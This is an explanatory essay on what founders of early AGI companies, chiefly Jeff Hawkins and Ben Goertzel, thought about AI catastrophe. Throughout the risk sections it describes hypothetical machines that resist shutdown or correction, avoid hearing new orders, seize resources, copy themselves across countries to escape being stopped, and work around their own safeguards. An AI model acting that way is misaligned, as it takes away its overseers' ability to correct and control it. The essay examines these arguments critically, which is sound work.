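# What the founders of early alternative AGI companies thought about AI catastrophe

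## The companies, their founders and the argument they were answering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across a wide range of domains, as people do. Most AI is narrow. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, give the example of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could outperform him at almost nothing else. Between about 2000 and 2015, while most of the field worked on narrow problems, several small companies set out to build AGI. Their founders disagreed about what intelligence is and whether an AGI would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future.

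The seven relevant companies are Numenta, Vicarious, Novamente, GoodAI, NNAISENSE, Self-Aware Systems and Susaro. They count as alternatives because none of them started from the method behind today's best-known systems, large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose many adjustable connections loosely resemble those between brain cells, and it learns by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Developers have improved these models largely by adding more text, connections and computing power. The label "alternative" partly reflects hindsight. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the boom in large neural networks to 2012, and most of the seven founders had settled on their ideas about intelligence before then.

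### Seven routes to AGI

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, according to *Jeff Hawkins*, a profile by Stanford University's STVP. They wanted to work out how the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, works and to build machines on the same principles. Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory holds that the neocortex consists of thousands of similar columns, which each learn models of the world and vote on what is there. A machine built this way would learn continuously, by moving and sensing, from little data. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) call this approach an "alternative, complementary" form of AI, so they do not present it as a straight replacement for scaled neural networks.

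In January 2025 Numenta moved this research into an independent nonprofit, also called the Thousand Brains Project. Viviane Clay runs it with a team of seven, and Hawkins advises it and sits on its board. Numenta now sells technology that makes language models run faster and more cheaply.

George had left long before then. In 2010 he and Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious, which also took the brain as its guide but began with the senses, especially vision, because of vision's role in early childhood development. Investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg put in $250 million, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 293*, Clark (2022) remembered Vicarious as a lab that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. By then its business was renting out robots.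 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought the business in 2022 and hired Phoenix, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab. Google brought Intrinsic in-house in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI* (2026).

The mathematician Ben Goertzel thinks no single method will be enough to build AGI. He founded Novamente in the early 2000s to pursue integrative AGI, which combines several kinds of learning, reasoning and memory in one architecture, and later carried the design into OpenCog, an open-source project. Its current version, Hyperon, combines neural networks with systems that reason by explicit logic and programs that improve by a kind of artificial evolution. Goertzel also co-founded SingularityNET, a marketplace where developers sell AI services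 over a blockchain so that no one company controls them; DEXTools' *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?* dates its launch to December 2017. Novamente has dropped from view, but Goertzel has continued the work. He heads SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a grouping of blockchain projects, according to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*.

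Marek Rosa, who runs a video game studio, founded GoodAI in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. Rosa thought a machine should accumulate skills gradually, as a pupil does, and in 2016 the company began designing a "School for AI". GoodAI has since turned to language-model agents, to which it adds a long-term memory. In November 2025 it spun out a drone business. According to GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2025), the drone prototypes take their orders from a language model in the cloud. The intended customers range from fire brigades to defence. In August 2026 GoodAI posted an essay proposing that humans and AIs evolve together.

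Unlike the other companies, NNAISENSE worked entirely on neural networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the field's pioneers, founded it with colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, in September 2014. According to DataCareer's *NNAISENSE*, its ultimate goal was to market general-purpose AIs. It differed from the later language model companies in how its AI was meant to learn. Schmidhuber had argued since the early 1990s for machine curiosity, which means rewarding a program for finding patterns it could not predict before, so that it looks for things to learn. The company spent its early years on contracts in steel, glass and other industries. The German asset manager ACATIS bought the whole company in October 2025, and NNAISENSE now develops a model of financial markets for its owner's exclusive use (ACATIS, 2025).

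Self-Aware Systems and Susaro were much smaller and left little public record. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, ran Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, California, while he was writing about software that understands and rewrites itself. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, founded Susaro on the belief that a mind works through a very large number of weak constraints acting together, with no single rule controlling it. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed Susaro among the AGI projects active in 2020. It is unclear whether either company is operating in 2026.

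Several of these companies, or their successors, now build on language models or sell services to people who do. Their founders' claims about safety usually concern the machines they meant to build, and may not apply to the ones their companies now use.

### The case for catastrophe

The worry is older than any of these companies. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that developed the early case for AI risk and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Burden et al., its first aim was to build advanced AI safely. Yudkowsky expected the first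 self-modifying machine beyond human level to have nearly absolute power over the physical world, at least potentially. The outcome would then depend on whether it was a Friendly AI, the institute's term for an AGI whose design keeps it reliably beneficial to humans. The institute later stopped trying to hasten such a machine and concentrated on the dangers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected the arguments in his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year GoodAI and NNAISENSE opened. Goertzel (2026) continues the dispute in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, where he traces the same history up to Yudkowsky's recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and calls that book's thesis "extremely incorrect".

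Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Machines capable enough to count as AGI will have goals.
2. Those goals may differ from ours.
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to resist correction and to gather resources.
4. The machine may become too capable for people to stop.

If all four hold, an AGI could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. Someone who rejects any one of them has an answer to this version of the argument, but people could still use an obedient machine to wage war or seize power. Because the list uses the word "may" twice, a person can also accept all of it and still think catastrophe unlikely. Much of the founders' disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is rather than whether it is possible.

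People expect machines to have goals partly because of how researchers define intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On that definition, a system with no goals has no intelligence to measure, and when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will usually get its way. Hawkins rejects this definition. For him, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and a model has no more desires than a map does. Drives and emotions come from the parts of the brain outside the neocortex, which he calls the old brain and which Numenta never planned to copy.

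Hawkins's machine resembles what other writers call tool AI, which answers questions or builds models on request and pursues no goals of its own. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that a collection of such tools could do AI research at a superhuman level without including any goal-seeking agent. Everitt and colleagues report two replies. Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen accept that goalless machines are possible but doubt that everyone would stop at building them, because a tool is worth more the more tasks it can take over, and this incentive would be strongest for rival developers. The other reply is that a system of many tools might behave like an agent even though none of its parts does.

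Goal misalignment means that a machine pursues a goal that differs from what its makers or users want, even if it has no malice. Bostrom's standard illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Capping the number does not obviously help, because a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never completely rule out a miscount, so it has a reason to keep recounting with ever more equipment.

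Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal, so a very clever machine could still pursue a stupid one. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which does not determine what a machine plans for. Goertzel called the thesis "dishonest" in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, and compared alignment to good parenting. He objects that what could exist in principle tells us little about the minds that people will in fact build and raise. Loosemore objects instead to stories like the paperclip one. He argues that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand that it had misread its instructions, and that a sensible design would make it act on that understanding.

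Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, so even an innocuous goal can cause trouble. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to compute digits of π would both have to stay on to do their work. Omohundro, one of the seven founders, supplied an early version of this reasoning while at Self-Aware Systems, and so helped to write the argument that others were answering. Everitt and colleagues add that a machine would try to preserve its present goals, since a future version with other goals would not pursue them. They also allow exceptions, since a machine might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, if that won it better deals.

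An off switch is an awkward remedy. Burden et al. summarise an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of a machine that assigns a value to letting people switch it off. If the value is too low, the machine resists, and if it is too high, the machine has a reason to behave so badly that its overseers must switch it off. Setting the value so that the machine is indifferent gives it a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever those risks go badly. The analysis assumes a machine that consistently maximises some quantity. People do not obviously do this, and Burden et al. note that human-level intelligence therefore cannot require it. Hawkins goes further and thinks a machine will have no wish to survive unless someone builds one in. Schmidhuber accepts that machines will set their own goals, but expects little conflict with humans, partly because most of the resources machines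 could use are in space.

The most dramatic reason to think people couldn't step in is a hard takeoff, a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI through self-improvement. Bostrom suggests that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would give it more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. The computer scientist Toby Walsh replies that speed is not intelligence, since a dog will never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thinks. Self-improvement might also bring smaller and smaller returns. But a machine could slip out of control without a sudden jump, for instance after people had come to depend on it, so ruling out a hard takeoff would weaken the premise that people couldn't step in but wouldn't disprove it.

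Hawkins and Goertzel could both be called sceptics, but they disagree about how quickly machine intelligence could grow. Hawkins thinks a runaway is impossible because gathering new knowledge from the physical world takes time, however fast the machine. Goertzel expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take months, but is still optimistic.

The founders of GoodAI and Vicarious took a more practical approach and backed work on safety. In January 2018, GoodAI ran a public competition on how to avoid the harms of an AI race, in which developers may cut back on safety to build AGI first. This concern is as much about the developers as about the AGI, since a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to continue even while it can still stop.

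## Jeff Hawkins: intelligence is a model of the world and has no goals

Jeff Hawkins rejects the case for catastrophe. He thinks engineers could build a brain-like machine that runs a million times faster than a human brain, and that some of these machines would outdo every human physicist and mathematician, but he denies that this ability would give them any wishes. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he writes that people who warn of extinction argue "without any understanding of what intelligence is", so he begins his answer to them with the brain.

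### The neocortex and the old brain

The human neocortex is a sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick and, spread flat, the size of a large dinner napkin. It makes up about three quarters of the brain. Hawkins credits it with almost everything people call intelligence, including vision, language, mathematics and engineering. He places hunger, fear, sexual desire and the wish to survive in the old brain. A crocodile has no proper neocortex, yet it finds its way around and looks after its young. Hawkins similarly told the podcaster Lex Fridman in *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence* (2021) that the hummingbird in his back garden cares about its offspring without being especially clever. On this view, the wish to live is much older than intelligence and does not depend on it.

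Hawkins also thinks that the whole neocortex runs a single learning procedure. Its circuits look much the same in the areas that handle sight, touch and language. Blind people use their visual areas for other purposes. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which left little time for many new abilities to evolve, but plenty for an existing circuit to be duplicated. People can also learn skills they did not evolve to have, such as programming computers. If Hawkins is right, engineers can copy this one procedure and leave out the rest of the brain. If intelligence depended instead on dozens of specialised organs, some of them emotional, a machine might need the emotions as well.

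The procedure learns a model of the world. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar water bottle already expects the cap to turn a certain way and make a small cracking noise. If the cap turns the other way, the person is surprised, notices the error and corrects the model. Hawkins compares this model to an architect's model of a house, which people can use to see how the house would look from the garden or how far the garage is from the pool. The model has no preference for one answer over another. His favourite comparison is a map, which people can use for good or ill but which "has no motivations on its own".

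Many neuroscientists would dispute Hawkins's anatomy. Crocodiles and birds have a brain region called the pallium, which is closely related to the mammalian neocortex, so the neocortex is not as new as he suggests. The human neocortex also constantly exchanges signals with the thalamus, the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, all of which he counts as old. His argument could still hold, because it depends on a division between learning and wanting, which need not follow the edge of the neocortex. A more defensible division would separate the parts that learn from scratch from those that arrive with drives built in, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. But this suits Hawkins less well, because it puts part of the basal ganglia on the learning side, and the basal ganglia probably help to mark some plans as more worthwhile than others.

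### How a machine would come by its goals

Hawkins illustrates the division of labour between the old brain and the neocortex with an imaginary conversation. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that two places nearby have had food in the past, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where tigers live. It mentions the tigers "calmly and without value", as one more fact about the field. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases cortisol and other chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop the plan. Without the old brain, the neocortex would still have an accurate account of both routes but no reason to take either.

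Hawkins infers from this that a machine with only the neocortex's abilities would not want to eat, reproduce or stay switched on, and that designers would have to add such desires deliberately. He asked Fridman to imagine a machine that understands the world deeply and does not care whether anyone destroys it. Fridman was not sure such a machine was possible, and suggested that a sense of its own mortality might help a machine get things done. Hawkins replied that people do not learn the desire to live, because evolution built it into them.

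That explains well where people get the desire, but it only partly answers Fridman. Hawkins's argument is weakest here, because instrumental convergence could lead a machine to protect itself even if nobody gave it a love of life.

Hawkins makes two more comparisons. He argues that a very smart car could learn its owner's habits and a great deal about the world, but it would not get tired of driving and decide to do something else. Similarly, no program can add a register, a small unit of storage inside the processor, to the computer it runs on, and Hawkins thinks a machine modelled on the neocortex would be just as unable to give itself a new goal. The second comparison works if a goal is a fixed part that engineers install, like a register. But if a machine can form goals as it learns, the way it forms beliefs, its fixed hardware offers little reassurance.

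Hawkins thinks intelligent machines can be conscious, and he explains self-awareness largely as a machine's memory of what it has recently done. In his view, a conscious machine could still be indifferent to its own survival. He doesn't consider it a crime to switch one off, which he has jokingly compared to going to sleep at night.

Hawkins does want to build machines that have goals. He would like robots to construct a settlement on Mars, and they would be useless for that without goals. A complete machine, as he described it to Fridman, needs a counterpart of the neocortex, a physical or virtual body, some goals, and some sense of what it should not do. He called how to build in those last parts "a very interesting problem". His claim that intelligence has no goals therefore applies only to the counterpart of the neocortex. The safety of the whole machine depends on what people add to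 that component, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who accepts much of Hawkins's neuroscience, thinks nobody yet knows how to do that part.

### The risk chapter of *A Thousand Brains*

Hawkins spends a chapter of about ten pages on the existential risks of machine intelligence. Much of it concerns goal misalignment, which he compares to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. In his scenario, someone asks a machine to do a job and later asks it to stop, but the machine treats the second request as an obstacle to the first and does anything it can to finish. Hawkins says this danger depends on two "improbabilities". The machine would have to accept one request and ignore later ones, and it would have to be able to take control of enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it.

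Hawkins thinks a machine is unlikely to obey one request and then ignore later ones, because somebody would have to design it that way, and he doesn't see why anyone would. A model of the world has no goals, so nothing in it would favour the first request over the next.

As for resources, Hawkins thinks the machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. He considers blackmail as a shortcut, in which a machine in charge of nuclear weapons threatens to use them if anyone interferes. But he points out that people could do the same, and that societies already guard against it. No one person controls the entire internet or can launch a nuclear missile alone. Hawkins would apply the same caution to machines.

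This advice is sensible, and it would help even if Hawkins were wrong about goals. But it works only while people follow it, and a machine might be able to avoid being stopped by having copies on enough computers in enough countries, without needing most of the world's infrastructure.

Hawkins's argument is persuasive largely because two unlikely things would both have to happen: a machine would have to disobey and also seize resources. He gives no figures, but suppose each had a one in a hundred chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be one in ten thousand. They are probably not independent, because a machine that disobeyed in order to finish its task would have a reason to gather resources that helped it avoid interruption. The combined risk could then be much closer to one in a hundred.

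In the chapter, Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features. He mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which in Asimov's fiction forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey, but says they don't necessarily suit every kind of intelligent machine. His own example is his car, which follows his commands until it detects that he is about to hit something, then ignores him and brakes. He told Fridman that intelligent machines would also sometimes refuse orders, because their designers had told them when to refuse and not to serve purposes of their own.

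Unlike a car, which doesn't try to get around its own brakes, a machine whose goals conflicted with its safeguards might try to get around them, and it would understand how they worked. Hawkins doesn't discuss this case at length, presumably because he thinks sensible designers would never create the conflict.

### The dangers Hawkins accepts

Hawkins told Fridman that AI is a dangerous technology, perhaps more so than others, and that he was "totally worried about it". In 2019 he listed privacy, false beliefs and intelligent weapons among the things people should worry about. He disagrees with the pessimists only on the claim that an AI system would cause human extinction by itself. When Fridman remarked that humans are very good at surviving, Hawkins went further and said he did not think AI systems would ever try to wipe them out.

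Fridman pressed him with the example of Twitter's recommendation algorithm. Engineers could understand how it worked and still fail to foresee what it would do to societies once millions of people used it. Hawkins accepted the point about use, noting that the inventors of the computer could not predict what others would do with it, such as writing viruses. But he distinguished unpredictable effects from changes that cannot happen unless somebody makes them happen, and he put a machine acquiring its own purposes in the second group. On this view, a machine without its own purposes could still do enormous harm through the way people used it.

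Hawkins worries most about self-replication. He says an engineered virus could kill everyone without having any intelligence. The paperclip story does not impress him for the same reason. In effect, bacteria already turn as much of the world as they can into more bacteria, and they have killed huge numbers of people. In 2019 he argued that making such a replicator intelligent would, if anything, limit where it could go and what it could do.

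That last claim is doubtful, because intelligence would help a replicator get past the defences people put in its way. Bacteria do spread because they are tiny and need very little, and a thinking machine would be harder to copy than a microbe.

Fridman objected that companies would have good commercial reasons to build factories that make robots, and eventually to automate the whole process. Hawkins answered that society should regulate this, as it regulates other profitable but harmful activities. He also did not expect anyone to build a truly self-replicating factory within a hundred years, because it would have to find its own materials and energy, run its whole supply chain and build further factories with no human help. A program, however, can copy itself in seconds, and Hawkins's rule against creating self-replicating systems of any kind covers the virtual world too.

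The rule is clear, but it is addressed to designers. It does not cover a machine that copies itself because copying helps with some other job. Hawkins thinks this cannot happen unless someone builds it in. He expects intelligent machines to reduce other dangers, for instance by helping people understand and deal with climate change. He points out that computers in the wrong hands are dangerous too, and that people accept this because computers are so useful.

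### Why human intelligence gets its own chapter

Two chapters after the one on machines, Hawkins turns to "The Existential Risks of Human Intelligence", which follow from his account of the brain. People have a neocortex that can invent nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but they also have an old brain that evolved to survive and reproduce. On this account, a machine with only the equivalent of a neocortex would be safer than a person.

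Hawkins told Fridman that he was disappointed in humanity, himself included, because people find it hard to separate their reason from their evolutionary inheritance. Murder, rape and making other people miserable can all be successful ways of passing on genes, he said. The book therefore discusses how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. It also has a chapter on false beliefs, since a brain can act on a wrong model of the world as readily as on an accurate one.

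Hawkins does not think people can escape the problem by merging with machines. Reading and writing the signals of billions of brain cells would require detailed knowledge of what each type of cell does, and a person with an implant would still be mortal. Uploading a mind to a computer appeals to him even less. The copy might feel like the original, but the original would still exist and would be unlikely to agree to be destroyed.

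Hawkins instead proposes estate planning for humanity. Satellites orbiting the sun could store a regularly updated archive of human knowledge, so that if people destroyed themselves, a later intelligent species could find it. A large object circling the sun could block a little of its light in a pattern that no planet would produce, so that distant observers could infer that intelligent beings had once lived here. Eventually intelligent machines could carry human knowledge beyond the solar system, where he doubts people will ever go. He compares these machines to children, who resemble their parents in some ways and outlive them.

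Fridman asked Hawkins whether he would be content for humans to vanish if their knowledge survived. Hawkins said he did not want humans to die out, but if they did, he would rather their knowledge outlived them. He values knowledge far above genes. A universe without people would still hold much of what he cares about if it had machines that understood what people had learned, whereas most definitions of existential risk count human extinction as the worst case or close to it. This may help explain why the prospect of machines that surpass people excites him more than it frightens him, but it does not support his claim that machines will not kill us.

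### From the 2014 talk to the meeting on Russell

Hawkins had settled on the main points years before the book. He told a conference in 2014 that AI was not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate was, according to Jurvetson's *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014). Hawkins also said of the effort to understand how the cortex works, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe."

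In June 2016 Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, his co-founder at Numenta, appeared on the technology podcast *Recode Decode*. Christy recounts in *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast* (2016) that the host, Kara Swisher, asked whether the human brain was getting better and suggested that that year's events pointed the other way. Hawkins reframed the question as how humanity could embrace more of the new brain and shed more of the old. He was already treating the old brain as a problem for people as well as something to leave out of machines. By 2019 he was saying that he was not at all worried about existential threats from AI and that the arguments for them sounded hollow.

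In August 2020 he disputed one of those arguments at a Numenta research meeting about *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's standard example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. Hawkins found this hard to believe and said that people do not behave that way. He said he might pursue something aggressively himself, but if someone asked him to stop, he would say OK. He could not see why a machine given a new objective would keep pursuing the old one.

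Russell's argument is about the time before the robot receives its new objective. Suppose the robot can tell that its owner is about to ask for tea instead. It still has only the old objective, which fetching tea would not achieve, so it has a reason to avoid hearing the request. Once its objective had changed, the robot would fetch the tea willingly, as Hawkins expects.

Hawkins took Russell to be saying that a machine with any objective will always find a way to prevent interference, and he was right to doubt that. A machine whose objective was to do what its owner currently wanted would have no reason to stop its owner from interfering. A machine also would not resist if it could not plan ahead or did not know it had an off switch.

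Hawkins's colleague Subutai Ahmad raised a different worry at the same meeting. He thought a machine that did whatever any passing human asked would be very dangerous. This is a problem for Hawkins because it gives designers a good reason to build a machine that ignores some later requests, which might come from a thief or a terrorist. Designers would then have to decide whose orders counted, how the machine would recognise those people, and what it should do when they disagreed. Another participant suggested that the machine could propose each action and wait for approval. That would help if its proposals were honest and complete, which designers would also have to ensure. When the book came out the following year, Hawkins was still asking why anyone would design a machine that accepted a first request and ignored the rest.

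### The debate with Sam Harris

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who takes the danger seriously, argued with Hawkins about it in July 2021. Harris's *The Future of Intelligence* (2021) covered the alignment problem, the distinction between reason and emotion, and the difference between bad outcomes and existential ones.

*Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account of the conversation, reports Harris's argument that machines will think so much faster than people that even their makers will not understand what is going on inside them. He argued that something so complex must offer countless ways to get into grave danger by accident, however careful people are. Hawkins agreed that there was risk but not that it was existential. He said that people who feared extinction were confusing intelligence with the way humans have treated animals and one another. In his view, an intelligent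 machine would be much more like a smart computer, unless its makers put something bad into it. He said they could do that, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that."

Hawkins was right that speed does not create motives, since a map that updates a million times a second still has no goals. But Harris's worry did not depend on machines having human or bad motives. He feared that people would make a mistake in something too complicated for them to check. The remark about cars does not answer that, because manufacturers do build dangerous cars by accident and then recall them. The listener was unconvinced for another reason. If the norms of decent engineers are the only safeguard against disaster, people are protected only while those norms last.

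According to Summify's *The Future of Intelligence*, a machine-written summary of the episode, Harris also doubted that reason and emotion separate as cleanly as Hawkins's argument requires. The two men discussed evidence that people tend to accept a statement as true before they check it, and that repeating a false statement makes it more believable. If the neocortex works like this, its model of the world is biased, and a faithful copy of the neocortex might have the same biases. Such a machine would be unreliable, perhaps dangerously so, but it could still have no goals.

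A few weeks later Hawkins told Fridman that he thought the real disagreement was over how well each side understood the technology. Harris had used the word "intuition", and Hawkins had seized on it. He said that people who were afraid were guessing about something they did not understand, while he was building the machine he described and understood it well enough to know what it would do.

This reply would be powerful if Hawkins had a finished machine, but in 2021 he had a theory, a list of engineering problems and an optimistic estimate of a few years to solve them. The five years he had allowed in 2014 had already passed. He also admitted to Fridman that parts of the theory might be wrong, including the claim that each column of the neocortex is an independent modelling system. His argument about risk could still hold if that claim were wrong, because it depends on learning being separate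 from drives. But his confident claims about how a complete machine would behave went well beyond what he had been able to test.

### Language models and successors to humanity

Hawkins does not appear to have changed his mind since ChatGPT made language models famous. In *AI will not destroy humanity* (2023), Sima asked him whether AI threatened human survival. Hawkins said it would not turn on people and destroy them, and referred to his book for the reasons. He named misinformation and warfare as the obvious problems. He expected the changes AI brings to be largely positive, although some people would lose their jobs and need help.

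In the same interview, Hawkins said that chatbots capture only the statistics of text. He said people learn by moving about, touching things and seeing what happens, and that without this ChatGPT would "forever be limited in what it can do". In *AI Isn't Intelligent*, on the podcast Life With Machines, he dismissed deep learning, the method behind language models, as elaborate pattern matching. He also predicted that machines that worked more like a human mind would eventually surpass human intelligence.

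Hawkins therefore has two reasons for calm. He thinks language models understand too little to be intelligent, and that brain-like machines will understand a great deal but have no goals beyond those their designers give them. The first reason is weaker now that developers connect language models to tools and machinery, as GoodAI has done with its drones. Hawkins had told Fridman that the movement needed for learning could be virtual, and that a system might explore the internet by following links. A language model that browses and acts online has at least some of what he said ChatGPT lacked.

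The comparison with a map also fits such a system poorly. Developers who train a model to carry out long tasks give it something that works like a goal, and Hawkins's argument then depends on whether they did this well.

Hawkins is also still interested in what comes after humanity. In 2024 he was a guest on Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory*, in a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. The episode, Faggella's *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us* (2024), is named after the main idea in Hawkins's estate planning for humanity. He also advises the Thousand Brains Project, which develops its technology as open-source software. The 2023 interview is still his most recent clear public statement that AI poses no direct existential risk, and he has not publicly retracted it.

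## Ben Goertzel: AGI could kill everyone, but nobody has shown that it probably will

Ben Goertzel has been arguing with the Singularity Institute since it opened, and for a while he held a post there. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky through futurist mailing lists in the late 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, the New York company where Goertzel was trying to build AGI, and urged the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed Goertzel a programming language with which Yudkowsky planned to build AGI himself, as Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025).

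In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, which started from Novamente's code. Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership, the institute decided OpenCog no longer fitted its plans. Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

He remained on good terms with the institute's leaders, but some of its supporters told him in blog comments that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought success would kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied in October 2010 with an essay that he has defended, with some changes, ever since.

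### The "Scary Idea"

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) disputes the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". This is his own wording of the claim, and he meant it to be fair.

Goertzel agrees that AGI is a potential existential risk and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, and he thinks the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. He objects to the claim that human extinction from AGI is "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for that claim, so he assembled one from four premises he had often heard.

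| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but he isn't convinced. Great intelligence might bring empathy with it, or it might not. |
| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for ours. | He doubts it. Human values have kept changing, take many forms and seem fairly robust. |
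| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could do little to stop it. | Possible, but he can't estimate the odds. He thinks it very unlikely before a machine has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and expects progress to that point to be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff from an AGI that is not provably friendly will very probably produce a machine with no respect for humans' right to exist. | He has no strong sense of the probability. It depends on features of the AGI that people will discover by experimenting with early versions. |

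Goertzel grants that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true. His responses mostly express uncertainty, which is enough to answer someone who says that doom is almost certain, but doesn't show that doom is unlikely.

Goertzel's answer about fragile values partly misses the worry, which is mainly that designers will leave something out. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, but always in people who felt pain, got bored and needed one another, so we can learn little from that history about a machine that lacks one of those things.

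He later accepted part of this. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) agrees with Yudkowsky that short summaries of human values carry their usual meaning only within human culture. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel thinks this is a reason not to write an AGI's values down as a formula, and that a machine could absorb them by dealing with people instead. He now considers values robust if a mind learns them, though still fragile if somebody writes them down. This is easier to defend than his earlier position, provided machines can learn values in this way.

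Goertzel has moved a long way towards the institute's view of takeoff. In a 2026 debate, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he expected a massive jump in ability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI. He argued that such a machine could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its software alone, and that better chips could bring a similar gain after another year or two. He said the only reason he didn't expect the jump within a week was that the machine might be careful about altering itself.

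That makes his 2010 answer much less reassuring. If progress toward human-level AGI is gradual, people can study weaker machines along the way, but they would have a year or less to act on what they learned from the first machine to match human abilities. Goertzel's optimism therefore depends heavily on that machine's goals.

### Random minds and the minds that people build

Goertzel's best argument is that nobody plans to pick a mind at random. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture to a class he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembers it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. He asked why, and she said that a mind drawn from the space of possible minds had effectively no chance of being friendly. He answered that he meant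 to build a particular mind, with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and to raise it carefully. She replied that the risk was still above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel told this story in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with five other people connected with the institute. He asked the institute to disown the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

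Muehlhauser agreed that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details. Meanwhile, he offered a recent paper he had written with Salamon, in which they claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value, a claim Goertzel called almost obvious.

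Goertzel was right about this. Most possible minds would be indifferent to people, but we can't predict from that how the minds engineers build will turn out, just as we can't predict whether a bridge will fall down from the fact that most possible arrangements of steel would.

The dialogue appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters, where one reader gave a better version of the argument. In this version, a hard takeoff would make an AI enormously powerful, and its goals would become permanently fixed as it came to understand itself. If those goals left out anything that matters to humans, the results would be horrible. Human values are also not a natural category, so a machine has little chance of arriving at them by itself.

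In this version, the builders have to hit a small target, and coming close isn't enough. Goertzel's reply about random minds doesn't answer this argument. The dispute is then about how small the target is and how well people can aim. Goertzel told Shapira that a random child might not love him, but that his own children are not random, because he raised them. Shapira answered that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that an AGI's designers would have to build in the capacity for compassion before upbringing could help.

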